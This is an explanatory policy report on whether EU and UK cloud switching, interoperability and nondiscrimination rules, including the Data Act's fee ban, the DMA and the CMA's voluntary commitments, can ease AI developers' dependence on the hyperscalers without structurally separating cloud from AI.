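# Cloud switching, interoperability and nondiscrimination rules as alternatives to separating cloud from AI

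## How dependence on a few cloud providers affects AI developers

Cloud switching, interoperability and nondiscrimination rules are laws that govern how cloud providers treat their customers. These providers run data centres and rent out servers, storage and software over a network. AI developers depend on them more than most businesses do, because few developers own enough machines to train and run a large model. The largest providers, known as hyperscalers, are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Their parent companies also build AI models and hold stakes in other firms that build them.

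One proposed answer to that overlap is structural separation, which bars a company from owning both the infrastructure and the businesses that compete on it. Amazon, for example, could rent out computing power or sell AI models, but not both. Lighter remedies don't restrict ownership. Switching rules, such as those in the EU's Data Act, limit the fees and obstacles customers face when changing providers. Interoperability rules require services from different providers to exchange data and work together, so that customers can combine them or replace one without rebuilding the rest. Nondiscrimination rules require a provider to give comparable customers, including its own units, comparable prices, terms and access. The most familiar form is common carrier law, which required railways and telephone companies to serve everyone on reasonable and equal terms.

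Separation, neutrality requirements and interoperability requirements can be combined, and *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) urged the US Congress to adopt all three in a single package. Whether the lighter neutrality and interoperability rules could be enough without separation depends on which harm they are meant to remedy, and that in turn depends on what AI developers buy and from whom.

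### What an AI developer rents

Ramzanali describes AI supply as a stack of four layers. The bottom layer is specialised chips, or accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Cloud companies install them in data centres, which form the second layer. Developers use those data centres to train models, by fitting them to large amounts of data, and for inference, which means running the finished models to answer users. The models are the third layer, and the applications that people and businesses use are the fourth.

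A developer that rents from a cloud company gets accelerators, storage for its training data and the networking that connects the machines. It can also rent managed databases, analytics, security tools and training tools, which the provider runs for it. Many of these products are similar across clouds, but they differ in programming languages, technical interfaces and tooling, so software written for one provider's version may need rewriting for another's.

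AI developers also reach customers through the cloud companies that supply their computing power. Each hyperscaler runs a catalogue of models (Amazon's is called Bedrock) that business customers can use within their existing cloud accounts. Customers can deploy almost any model outside the catalogue, but this takes more work. The hyperscaler therefore both rents computing power to developers and distributes their models, while offering its own models in the same catalogue.

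### How concentrated the market is

The usual figures for cloud market share come from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm. According to its *Cloud Market Growth Rate Rises Again in Q3; Biggest Ever Sequential Increase*, the estimates cover rented infrastructure, platform services (ready-made tools for building software on that infrastructure) and private clouds that a provider hosts. Haranas (2026) reported the latest worldwide shares in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, and Synergy's *Cloud Market Share Trends* gives those from a year earlier.

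| Share of worldwide spending | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 13% | 16% |
| All three | 63% | 61% |

The combined share has hardly changed since 2023, when it was also 61%, although quarterly spending has more than doubled to $168 billion. Ramzanali's figure of two thirds is slightly higher and probably older than its label suggests. It is labelled as the fourth quarter of 2024, but the Synergy release Ramzanali cites for it is dated 1 February 2024.

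National markets can differ. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority ended its *Cloud services market investigation* in July 2025. In its final decision, it identified Microsoft and AWS as the two largest providers, each with 30–40% of the UK market.

The cloud market is concentrated, but not unusually so by American standards. Ramzanali compares the hyperscalers with the top three US airlines, which hold 63% of their market, and the top three fixed broadband companies, which hold 68%. However, the cloud market shares cover all cloud spending, from hosting a retailer's website to training an AI model. The share of AI data centres is a more relevant measure, and Ramzanali puts the three hyperscalers' share at about six in ten worldwide.

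New companies have also entered the ranking. SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI in 2026, has 3% of the market. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, each have 2%. Anthropic is an unusual entry because it rents most of its computing power from companies ranked above it.

### Supplier, investor, distributor and rival

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has produced the fullest official account of how cloud companies and AI developers deal with each other. In January 2024 it ordered five companies, under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, to provide information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the partnerships that Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet each had with Anthropic. By the time FTC staff reported a year later, the three partnerships had involved more than $20 billion of investment. The FTC noted that each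 of the cloud partners also developed its own AI models. According to Ramzanali's summary of the findings, the deals combined equity with revenue shares, some control and exclusivity rights, commitments to spend money on the investor's cloud, and exchanges of information.

All three partnerships still exist in late 2026, on a much larger scale and with looser ties. Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic before April 2026. *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Amazon added $5 billion that April and offered up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic promised to spend at least $100 billion on AWS technology over ten years. Amazon's investment therefore returns to it as orders, which also give its in-house chips a large user. The stake was also the main source of the $53.4 billion in non-operating income that Amazon booked in the second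 quarter.

Amazon also sells Claude to its own cloud customers and keeps part of what they pay. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Anthropic counts everything customers pay through AWS, Azure and Google Cloud as revenue, then records the cloud companies' share as a cost. Amazon competes with Anthropic too, by developing its own models. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, has told investors that no single model will win the whole market and that having its own models helps Amazon control costs.

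Google is in much the same position. It supplies Anthropic with TPUs, sells Claude, owns a stake in Anthropic (14% in early 2025, according to Ramzanali) and competes with it through the Gemini models.

When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it had to disclose the risks to investors. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports its warnings about Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are all Anthropic's suppliers, shareholders, customers and competitors. They might "prioritize their own compute needs", and they might learn enough about Anthropic's business to improve their own strategies. Companies have good reason to list every risk they can, so these warnings are evidence that Anthropic is exposed, not that a supplier has done any of these things. The suppliers' leverage comes from providing computing power. Shareholder votes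 are probably not their main channel of influence, since a class of stock without ordinary voting rights is held primarily by "strategic business partners", according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

Microsoft's arrangement with OpenAI has changed the most. By June 2026 Microsoft had paid $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it promised OpenAI, and OpenAI has agreed to buy $250 billion of Azure services. The partnership used to be exclusive in important respects, but the companies changed those terms in April 2026, and OpenAI may now offer its models and products on other platforms. Amazon had announced in February that it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft has also invested in Anthropic and the French developer Mistral.

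The new terms also free Microsoft to compete directly with OpenAI, according to *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026). In June, Microsoft released seven models of its own. *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models* (Wheatley, 2026) covers a report from the following month that Microsoft was replacing both developers' models with in-house ones to save money.

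Large AI developers depend on their cloud providers but can also have leverage over them, unlike a start-up that rents a few hundred accelerators. Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, citing Microsoft's quarterly filing, that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. That gives Microsoft good reason to keep OpenAI running.

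### How far developers use several clouds

Multi-cloud means using two or more cloud providers at the same time. For an AI developer, it can mean selling its models through several clouds or running them on several.

Leading AI developers now normally sell their models through several cloud providers. In August 2025, Ramzanali found GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, only in Azure's catalogue, and Claude in those of AWS and Google. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's models were available on all three major US cloud platforms, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026). Claude is also on all three. OpenAI expanded to the other platforms after renegotiating a contract.

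Running on several clouds is harder, but Anthropic does so extensively. It rents computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, has smaller deals with the specialist providers Nscale and Lambda, and uses four families of chips: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Its own software assigns each job to a chip and a cloud, which holds down costs and makes Anthropic less dependent on any one supplier. Anthropic says the software took "years of significant investment to build". OpenAI also spreads its computing across providers. It has used CoreWeave as well as Azure, and it and Oracle are investors in Stargate, a venture that builds data centres only for OpenAI.

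Anthropic spreads its computing across several providers but still depends heavily on competitors. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion in commitments to buy cloud computing. At least $389.9 billion of that, or roughly four fifths, goes to Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceX and Microsoft, which all build rival models. Other totals drawn from the same filing are higher, depending on which leases and future capacity they include. Anthropic's response to this dependence is a programme called Anthropic Direct, under which it leases the computing equipment while partners find the sites and power and manage the data centres. The leases cost $125.2 billion over five years, which very few developers could afford.

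### Lock-in, foreclosure and scarcity

"Dependence on the cloud" covers at least three harms, and a rule that cures one may do nothing for another.

**Lock-in** is a customer's inability to leave a provider without large cost, delay or rebuilding. Some of the causes are technical: a customer that moves has to retrain staff, rewrite code and reconnect outside software, and a very large dataset takes time to transfer regardless of price. Others are commercial policies. Hyperscalers charge egress fees for moving data out of their clouds but no separate fee for bringing data in. They also give private discounts to customers who commit to a level of spending, and free credits to start-ups that are deciding how to build their systems. Ramzanali argues that these practices weaken competition even for customers who never leave, because a provider can ignore a threat to switch that it knows is empty.

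For the largest developers, contracts may limit switching more than any of this. Anthropic has the software to move work between clouds, but it owes much of its $475 billion in commitments no matter how little computing it uses. Kahn points out that Anthropic's own customers can mostly cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

**Foreclosure** occurs when a company that controls an input shuts out or weakens rivals who need it. A cloud company could do this to an AI developer by charging it more, serving it later, keeping its models out of the cloud catalogue, or using what it learns as a supplier to compete against it. There is some evidence for several of these practices. Ramzanali, drawing on the FTC staff report, writes that hyperscalers gave better prices to business partners, especially model developers they had invested in, and that one hyperscaler pushed a start-up down the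 queue for scarce chips to serve a large AI partner. The FTC staff also found that the partnerships give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that may be unavailable to others. MLex's *US FTC issues report on AI partnerships, investments study* (2025) adds a concern about access to engineering talent.

This fact-finding study covered three partnerships and did not find that anyone broke the law, and one delayed start-up does not establish a pattern. The incentive is still clear enough. Catalogue exclusivity looked like the clearest case in 2025, but it has since weakened for OpenAI's models, so the more pressing concern now is who gets chips first.

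**Scarcity** means that there are too few accelerators, or too few owners of them, whatever terms the owners offer. In June 2026, Microsoft turned to AWS for extra capacity because its software-hosting service GitHub was growing faster than Azure could accommodate (Hale, 2026, *Microsoft forced to turn to AWS to boost GitHub cloud capacity*). If the world's second-largest cloud company has to rent from the largest, a small developer may find nothing to rent, even with perfectly portable software and a guarantee of equal treatment.

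Cloud companies also lose less by shutting out rival AI developers when chips are scarce. If every chip already has a buyer, a cloud company can make rivals wait, and so favour its own models or its partner's, without losing a sale.

The chip shortage may ease as manufacturers increase production, but the shortage of data centre owners may persist because most entrants can't raise enough money to build on this scale. Owners outside the big three are nonetheless gaining ground. ServerNews' *Квартальный объём мирового рынка облачных инфраструктур вырос в полтора раза* (2026) lists Oracle, CoreWeave, Crusoe, Nebius and several others among the fastest-growing providers of the third quarter. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge.

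## Switching rules and the end of exit fees

Switching rules deal with lock-in, and the most detailed ones in force are in Chapter VI of the EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025. They give cloud customers a right to leave, set a timetable for the move and ban providers from charging for it from 12 January 2027. The UK has pursued much the same goal through voluntary terms with AWS and Microsoft.

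### A switch from notice to deletion

Suppose a European AI start-up keeps its data with AWS and wants to move to Google. The EU rules, as published on EUR-Lex, require AWS to set out the start-up's switching rights in a written contract and provide it before the start-up signs. To leave, the start-up gives notice, and a transition period follows. During the transition, AWS must keep the service running and secure, give reasonable help with the move and warn of any known risks to continuity. The old contract still applies, so the start-up keeps paying for the service.

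| Stage | Time limit | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Two months at most | Article 25(2)(d) |
| Transition | 30 calendar days at most | Article 25(2)(a) |
| Longer transition, if 30 days is technically unfeasible | Seven months at most; the provider must justify it within 14 working days of the request | Article 25(4) |
| Extension at the customer's choice | Once, for as long as the customer thinks appropriate | Article 25(5) |
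| Retrieval of data after the transition | 30 calendar days at least | Article 25(2)(g) |
| Deletion | After the retrieval period, if the switch succeeded | Article 25(2)(h) |

An ordinary switch therefore takes up to three months from notice, and a technically difficult one up to nine, unless the customer extends the deadline.

AWS must hand over the start-up's "exportable data", which means the data the start-up put into the service and the data generated by its use, including metadata. The start-up can also take applications and other digital assets that it has a right to use independently of the AWS contract. AWS can withhold its own trade secrets and intellectual property. The contract must list every category of data that can be moved and every category that AWS exempts, and AWS must maintain a public register of the formats in which it exports the data.

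The start-up can take its own code, but the code may not run on Google's cloud if it relies on a database that only AWS runs. For basic infrastructure such as servers and networks, AWS must take reasonable steps to help the start-up reach functional equivalence, meaning materially comparable results from the features both services share. Article 24 limits AWS's duties to its own services. Article 27 requires Google to cooperate in good faith, but neither company has to rewrite the start-up's software.

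### What the fee ban leaves out

Article 29 phases out switching charges. Until 12 January 2027, a provider may charge no more for a switch than the costs directly linked to it. After that date, it may not charge at all. The ban covers egress fees and any other fee for the help that the Act requires.

The Data Act's ban on switching charges doesn't cover early termination penalties. A developer who leaves a three-year contract after one year may still owe a penalty, and Article 29 sets no limit on the amount. The provider only has to disclose the penalty before the developer signs. Article 23 prohibits commercial and contractual obstacles to switching, which might rule out an extreme penalty. Ordinary penalties seem to be allowed, since the Act expressly excludes them from its definition of switching charges.

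Customers who use two clouds at once get less protection from fees than customers who switch. Article 34 lets providers charge for transfers between clouds used in parallel, at cost, with no end date. A developer that stores data in one cloud and trains models in another therefore pays each time the data moves. This at-cost cap covers only data sent to another provider or to the customer's own machines, so a developer pays the normal rate to send its models' answers to users.

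Article 31 sets lighter rules for custom-built services. A service qualifies if the provider built most of its main features, or all of its components, for one customer and doesn't sell it broadly through its catalogue. The fee ban and the functional equivalence duty don't apply to these services, but the customer keeps the notice and transition periods and the right to its data. Test versions that a provider offers for a limited time are exempt from the whole chapter.

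### Whether chips and models count

The Act applies to "data processing services", which Article 2(8) defines as digital services that give customers on-demand network access to a shared pool of scalable computing resources that they can take up and release with minimal effort. The definition does not mention accelerators or AI models.

Accelerators that a customer rents by the hour from a catalogue fit the Act's definition of a covered service well. A cluster that a provider builds for one developer and reserves for years is a harder case, because it is hardly a shared pool and takes much more than minimal effort to set up. Even if the Act covers it, the provider could argue that it is custom-built and therefore outside the fee ban. Providers are most likely to make these arguments about the largest AI contracts.

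Paid access to a model probably counts too, since each request runs on shared computing capacity that expands with demand. The right to switch would be less useful here, though, because a customer couldn't take the model itself, which the developer would protect as a trade secret. The customer could still take its prompts, the model's answers and any data it had supplied for fine-tuning (further training for a particular task).

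*Appendix N* of the UK Competition and Markets Authority's cloud inquiry describes the Data Act's egress provisions as rules for EU customers. Mistral, as a French company, can use them, but OpenAI and Anthropic probably can't for computing they buy in the United States under American contracts.

### Attempts to soften the Act

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to these rules in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal* describes the main change for switching, which is an exemption for custom-made services under contracts signed before 12 September 2025. Small and mid-sized providers would get a similar exemption. Neither exemption covers rented infrastructure, and Article 29 would still apply in both cases, so the hyperscalers would gain little on the servers and accelerators they rent out.

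EU governments have since proposed a compromise text that would expressly permit early termination penalties in fixed-term contracts, according to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus package proposes amendments to Data Act*. This change could matter more, because it would remove most of the doubt about Article 23 and confirm the largest gap in the fee ban. On enforcement, by contrast, the European Parliament's committees added provisions on oversight of the Act to their draft report, as MLex reported in June in *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

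None of this had become law by early October 2026. Parliament and governments were still negotiating then, according to BILL's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, an automated legislative tracker. Unless they finish quickly, the ban on switching charges will start in its original form.

### How the providers responded

The hyperscalers began cutting fees before the ban required them to. Google went furthest in September 2025, when it made transfers between clouds free for EU and UK customers who use several clouds at once. Microsoft capped the same transfers at cost on its standard network route. AWS published a register of export formats for its more than 200 services, and in October it clarified that customers could request credits for transfers between clouds while they were switching.

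All three already had programmes that waived egress fees for departing customers, but the conditions were narrow. In September 2024, AWS's programme gave customers 60 days to leave and required them to remove everything from their accounts, which excluded anyone who wanted to move one workload and keep the rest. The CMA concluded that the programmes made no material difference to its estimates of the cost of switching.

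### The UK's voluntary route

The CMA's 2025 investigation found that Amazon and Microsoft have significant market power in cloud services, and that egress fees and poor interoperability restrict switching and multi-cloud use. It recommended that the CMA's Board consider prioritising investigations into whether each company should have strategic market status (SMS), which would let the CMA impose legally binding conduct requirements.

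The CMA's Board chose to negotiate with Microsoft and AWS first. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), published on 31 March, sets out what they offered. Both agreed to waive egress fees for UK customers for at least 180 days once a customer decides to move even a single service. Microsoft's previous limit was 60 days and AWS's was 90. Both also agreed to charge no more than cost for transfers between clouds that a customer uses in parallel. Microsoft extended its terms to its faster premium network, which its free switching programme had excluded.

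The rest of the package concerned interoperability. AWS and Microsoft promised to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's, which spares customers some of the work of building a network across clouds. They also promised to give customers and competitors a way to request technical information and features, and to extend the standards they adopt under the Data Act to the UK. AWS set a flat price for its direct connections, with a free tier and no charge per gigabyte. That favours customers who regularly move a lot of data, whom the Data Act helps least.

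Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation* describes the commitments as non-binding, and the CMA can't fine either company for breaking them. But customers should be able to enforce the fee terms themselves, because Amazon announced an addendum to its UK contracts in *Delivering good outcomes for UK customers* (2026) and Microsoft promised to amend its own. Customers have no guarantee, however, that future contracts will contain the same terms.

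Critics doubted that this would be enough. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud provider Civo, argued that voluntary arrangements outside the SMS regime "will not provide real impact". ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction* also quotes Nicky Stewart of the Open Cloud Coalition, an industry group, who wanted swift action if the companies fell short. Civo competes with AWS and Microsoft and would benefit from tougher rules, but the objection doesn't depend on who makes it, because a company facing a possible investigation may behave well only while the threat lasts.

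The CMA defended the voluntary commitments on grounds of speed. Its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, called the approach "flexible" and "pragmatic" in UKTN's *CMA targets cloud and business software in competition push* (2026), and the Board kept the option of a formal investigation. In *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments*, the law firm Steptoe saw the commitments as a good sign for future dealings with the regulator. The speed argument is fair, because UK customers received new rights within weeks, whereas the CMA would have had to finish an SMS investigation before it could impose anything.

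Negotiation produced much less on software licensing. The CMA had found that Microsoft charges AWS and Google far more for some of its business software than it charges Azure customers, and by March the CMA had seen no material progress. It opened a strategic market status investigation into Microsoft's business software in May and proposed designating the company in October, with a final decision due by February 2027.

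The CMA published its six-month review of the cloud commitments on 16 October 2026. *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by then Amazon and Microsoft had dropped fees for moving data to another provider and had begun connecting their data centres to rivals'. Amazon's update from that week lists connections to Google and Oracle, with the one to Azure still in preview. The CMA wants more work on identity and access management, the systems that control which users and programs can reach which data, and on making software easier to move between providers. It then asked developers for evidence, by 3 December, on identity systems and Kubernetes, a widely used tool for running applications across many machines. Another update is due in spring 2027, and a full SMS investigation into cloud remains possible.

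The review moved from fees to engineering within six months, which suggests that fees were easier to fix and perhaps cheaper for the providers to give up.

### What it costs to leave

Actual spending on egress fees is a poor guide to whether they deter switching, because customers who find them too high stay put and pay nothing. The CMA's *Appendix M* instead uses the amounts of data that UK customers stored with AWS, Microsoft and Google to estimate what each would pay, at list prices, to move all of it once. The results were published only as ranges. The average fee was no more than 5% of a customer's annual cloud spending if spread over a typical three-year contract, or no more than 10% if paid in one year. When the fee was spread over three years, at least nine in ten customers would have paid under 5% a year. The smallest customers, who spent £1,000 to £10,000 annually, faced the highest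 share, and a small minority would have paid much more.

AWS and Microsoft thought these figures were too high. They wanted an average weighted by spending, which would count large customers more, and pointed out that many customers negotiate discounts on egress. The CMA kept the simple average because it wanted to know how customers of different sizes fare. It also noted that the calculation understates the burden on data-heavy work, because it compares the fee with a customer's whole cloud bill, although only that work incurs much of the fee. Oracle objected to using percentages at all, since a customer may balk at a $10 million charge even if it is a small share of spending.

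The cost and time of moving data depend heavily on the customer. For example, a customer moving five petabytes (five million gigabytes) would pay $250,000 at an illustrative $0.05 per gigabyte. The transfer would take about 4.6 days over an uninterrupted 100-gigabit-per-second connection. There may be no list price for a move this large. Microsoft told customers on its website to ask for a quote above 500 terabytes, a tenth of this amount, and AWS's price per gigabyte varies with volume.

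A $250,000 exit fee is trivial for a leading AI developer. OpenAI did $10 billion of business with Microsoft in one quarter, which works out to $250,000 every three minutes or slightly more. Moving an exabyte, 200 times as much data, would cost $50 million at the same price, equal to about eleven hours of that business.

Now take a start-up with the same five petabytes and a cloud bill of $2 million a year. The fee is an eighth of its annual bill, or about 4% a year over a three-year contract, which is enough to make it hesitate. Its other costs of leaving are at least as serious:

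| Cost of leaving (illustrative) | Amount | Does the Data Act ban it from January 2027? |
|---|---|---|
| Egress fee for five petabytes | $250,000 | Yes |
| Old provider's bill during a 30-day transition | about $165,000 | No |
| Five engineers, at $200,000 a year each, rewriting software for six months | $500,000 | No |
| Unspent part of a $6 million three-year commitment, after one year | up to $4 million | No |

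The last row comes from a committed-spend discount. Contracts differ in what happens if the customer spends less than it promised. If it owes the difference, moving work elsewhere saves it nothing until it has met its commitment, so a rival has to compete against a price of zero. This is true whether the customer moves a single workload or leaves entirely.

There is some evidence against giving these discounts too much weight. The CMA studied how common they are but recommended action only on egress fees, interoperability and Microsoft's licensing. It also found the discounts mostly among the largest customers. A small firm that pays month by month has no commitment to break, so the egress fee may well be its largest cost of leaving.

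Free credits affect start-ups earlier, and by the time the credits run out, switching providers may require rewriting the product. The Data Act guarantees that customers can take their data with them after a free offer, but it does not restrict the offer itself. Credits can also help a start-up switch, because a rival provider can offer its own credits to pay for the move.

Of the costs of switching clouds, the cost of rewriting software is the most likely to fall without any new rule. AWS and Microsoft have released AI tools that help customers move work from their own machines to the two companies' clouds. The CMA expects such tools to support moves between clouds in future, and expects coding agents to reduce the engineering effort "at least to a degree". These tools won't make it easier for customers to get out of their contracts.

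Hogg and Bulla (2026), in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, call the removal of egress fees "benignly unproductive" and want lawmakers to target the hyperscalers' product bundles. That is too dismissive of the benefit to customers with a lot of data and a modest computing bill, such as a research group with a large archive or a start-up with an unusually big dataset. They can save a significant amount if their software is portable and they haven't committed to further spending. A leading AI developer gains almost nothing from the ban because its spending commitments are far larger than any egress fee.

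## Interoperability duties

The EU's Data Act and Digital Markets Act (DMA) both contain duties that could help services from different clouds work together. These duties could reduce the engineering cost of leaving a provider, which the ban on switching charges doesn't cover. How much they could reduce it depends on which parts of an AI system already run on any cloud.

### Moving a model from AWS to Google

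Suppose a start-up has adapted an openly available model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It runs the model on Nvidia GPUs rented from AWS and wants to move to Google Cloud.

The model is the easiest part to move. With 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, it takes up 140 gigabytes, which would cost $7 to transfer at five cents a gigabyte. Common AI frameworks, such as PyTorch, can read the file on any cloud. Training data usually sits in standard formats too, and Google's storage service accepts many of the same commands as Amazon's.

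The surrounding software also moves fairly easily if the start-up has packed it into containers, which bundle each program with the libraries it needs so that it runs the same way on different machines. All three hyperscalers offer Kubernetes to run the containers. Most of the start-up's Kubernetes settings would carry over, but engineers would have to change the parts that request storage, network connections and particular machines, because each cloud handles these differently.

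Code that calls services only AWS runs, such as its DynamoDB database or its Bedrock model catalogue, needs more work to move. Google has counterparts to most of these services, but some behave differently even after engineers adapt the code to Google's interfaces. For example, two databases may both save a record but differ in how soon other users see the new version. Engineers can easily miss such a difference because the program still runs.

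Identity systems are harder still. *Gatekeepers in the Cloud*, a paper by the competition law professor Manganelli (2026) for Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation, lists them among the most durable causes of lock-in. An outside product such as Okta can handle staff sign-ins, but the rules for which program may read which data remain tied to the provider's own system. The start-up would have to rebuild its user directories, roles, access policies and links to outside software. A mistake could lock users out or expose their data.

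### Code tuned to one chip

If the start-up rents similar Nvidia GPUs from Google, the model's own code needs little change, because it can still use CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Very large training runs need some retuning, since each cloud connects its machines differently.

Moving to Google's TPUs is a bigger job because CUDA code doesn't run on them. Frameworks handle part of this work by translating a model's calculations for each type of chip, but developers often write the most demanding calculations by hand, as small programs called kernels that suit one chip's memory and layout. Engineers would have to replace any such kernels, work out again how to divide the model among chips, and check the model's answers and speed. Even if the model ran on the first day, it might be too slow to serve customers at a profit. Amazon's Trainium chips require similar work with Amazon's own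 tools.

CUDA ties a developer to Nvidia, but most clouds rent out Nvidia GPUs, so CUDA code can move between clouds. TPUs and Trainium make a developer less dependent on Nvidia, but they are available mainly from Google and Amazon, so code tuned to them can run in few other places. A start-up that takes a discount to use its cloud provider's in-house chip may therefore find it harder to switch providers. Few start-ups could build the kind of software that lets Anthropic move work between chips.

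Rewriting kernels may become much cheaper as coding agents improve. The task suits them because an agent can compare a new kernel's output and speed with the old one's. Errors in identity systems are harder to catch, since a test may not reveal that the new rules give someone too much access.

### What the Data Act requires

Article 30 of the Data Act, on the technical aspects of switching, treats basic infrastructure differently from higher-level services.

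When a customer switches infrastructure providers, the old provider must help it reach functional equivalence on the new service by supplying information, documentation, technical support and, where appropriate, tools. This duty applies only between services of the same type. If AWS offers a networking feature that Google lacks, neither company has to reproduce it for a customer switching to Google.

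For higher-level services, such as managed databases, the provider must offer open interfaces free of charge to customers and to the provider they are switching to. It must also publish enough information for others to write software that communicates with the service. This helps developers build tools that translate between services, but it doesn't make Google's database behave like Amazon's. AWS already documents its interfaces publicly, so the duty probably changes less than its wording suggests.

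Common standards could make higher-level cloud services more interoperable. Once the European Commission lists a standard for a type of higher-level service in an EU repository, providers have at least 12 months to make their services compatible with it. Where no standard exists, they only have to export the customer's data in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format.

Article 35, as published on EUR-Lex, requires the standards to address how services pass data to each other, read its format and interpret its meaning. The standards must also cover how services behave and which policies apply to them. Common behaviour would help the start-up most with its database, but is also the hardest to standardise.

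The Commission does not appear to have listed any of these standards by the time the duties took effect in September 2025, which left providers with only the export duty. Even a standard listed in December 2026 would not bind them before December 2027. Article 35 lets the Commission decide whether to request cloud standards at all. Article 33 requires it to request standards for "data spaces", which are shared arrangements for exchanging data, often within one industry. Those standards could help a developer find and read training data, but not move a model to another cloud.

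Article 30 also exempts providers from having to develop new technologies or services, hand over trade secrets or other protected intellectual property, or weaken security. AWS therefore doesn't have to build a tool that converts Trainium kernels for TPUs. The Act also can't do much about CUDA, because it regulates cloud services and Nvidia mostly supplies CUDA as the software for its chips.

Article 34 gives customers who use several clouds at once the open interfaces, standards and export rights, but not the help with functional equivalence. A developer that trains on AWS and serves its model from Google therefore has a weaker claim to help with its servers and networks than one that leaves AWS altogether.

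### Whether AWS and Azure are gatekeepers

The Data Act's duties apply to cloud providers generally, and national authorities enforce them. The DMA binds only gatekeepers, companies the Commission has designated because businesses depend on their platforms to reach customers. Amazon is a gatekeeper for its online marketplace and Microsoft for Windows, but the Commission had not designated any cloud service by early December 2026.

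The DMA presumes that a platform is an important gateway if it has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Cloud services fall short because, as Manganelli explains, the rules count as end users only people who deal directly with the cloud provider and pay it in some form. Millions of people may use an app that runs on AWS, but they are the app maker's customers. The business user test can also have the wrong effect, since a cloud company that drove independent software firms off its platform would have fewer business users and so be less likely to meet the threshold.

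The Commission can designate a company that does not meet the thresholds, and on 18 November 2025 it opened investigations into whether to designate AWS and Azure. A third investigation, opened the same day, is examining whether the DMA's duties work for cloud services. The Dutch competition authority, ACM, is helping with the investigations, although only the Commission can enforce the DMA.

On 25 June 2026 the Commission took the preliminary view that AWS and Azure should both be designated. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) cites their size, investment, entrenched customers and high switching costs. It also calls their AI tools and partnerships "a decisive factor in cloud procurement" and says the two services appear to keep much of the new demand from AI within their own ecosystems. The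 Commission therefore sees deals like Microsoft's with OpenAI as one reason Azure is hard to challenge.

The final decision is late. In October, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission had drafted a designation for November but might miss that date. On 6 December, *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026) cited a Reuters report in which two unnamed sources expected designation, but the Commission had still announced nothing. Amazon and Microsoft would have six months to comply after a decision, so the duties can't take effect before June 2027. Fines can reach 10% of a company's global sales, or 20% for repeated breaches.

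A designation could be vulnerable to a court challenge. Before the preliminary view, Manganelli warned that lock-in and size show how strong a gateway is, but can't prove that one exists. In its summary, the Commission calls both services gateways and supports this mostly with evidence of lock-in and size. Its full reasoning may be more careful.

Manganelli suggests two ways to fill the gap. The first is that catalogues such as Bedrock connect model developers with business customers, which makes them much more like the platforms the DMA was written for. The second is that Microsoft draws people into Azure through products such as Microsoft 365, even though they never choose a cloud provider themselves. The first argument matters more for AI developers, because it could bring the sale of their models under the DMA.

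### The DMA's duties applied to cloud

Many of the DMA's duties were designed for app stores, search engines and phones. Their value to an AI developer on AWS or Azure varies widely.

| DMA article | What a gatekeeper must do | Use to an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| 5(3) | Let sellers offer different prices elsewhere | Only if the Commission treats the model catalogue as a marketplace |
| 5(4) and 5(5) | Let businesses deal directly with customers, who can then use those purchases on the platform | Some, for selling models outside the catalogue |
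| 5(7) | Not force businesses to use its identification service | Possible, but untested for cloud |
| 6(2) | Not use business customers' non-public data to compete with them | Strong |
| 6(5) | Not rank its own products above similar rival ones | May cover the order of models in a catalogue, but not the queue for chips |
| 6(6) | Not restrict users from switching between apps and services reached through its platform | Disputed |
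| 6(7) | Give others the same access to hardware and software features as its own services | None, because it covers only operating systems and virtual assistants |
| 6(9) and 6(10) | Give users and businesses free access to their data | Some, but it doesn't make software portable |
| 6(12) | Give businesses fair and nondiscriminatory access | None, because it covers only app stores, search engines and social networks |
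| 6(13) | Not set disproportionate conditions for ending a service | Possible limit on early termination penalties |

The DMA's most demanding interoperability rules, Article 6(7) and a separate rule for messaging apps, do not cover cloud services. News reports on the case are therefore only loosely correct when they include interoperability among the duties that AWS and Azure would face.

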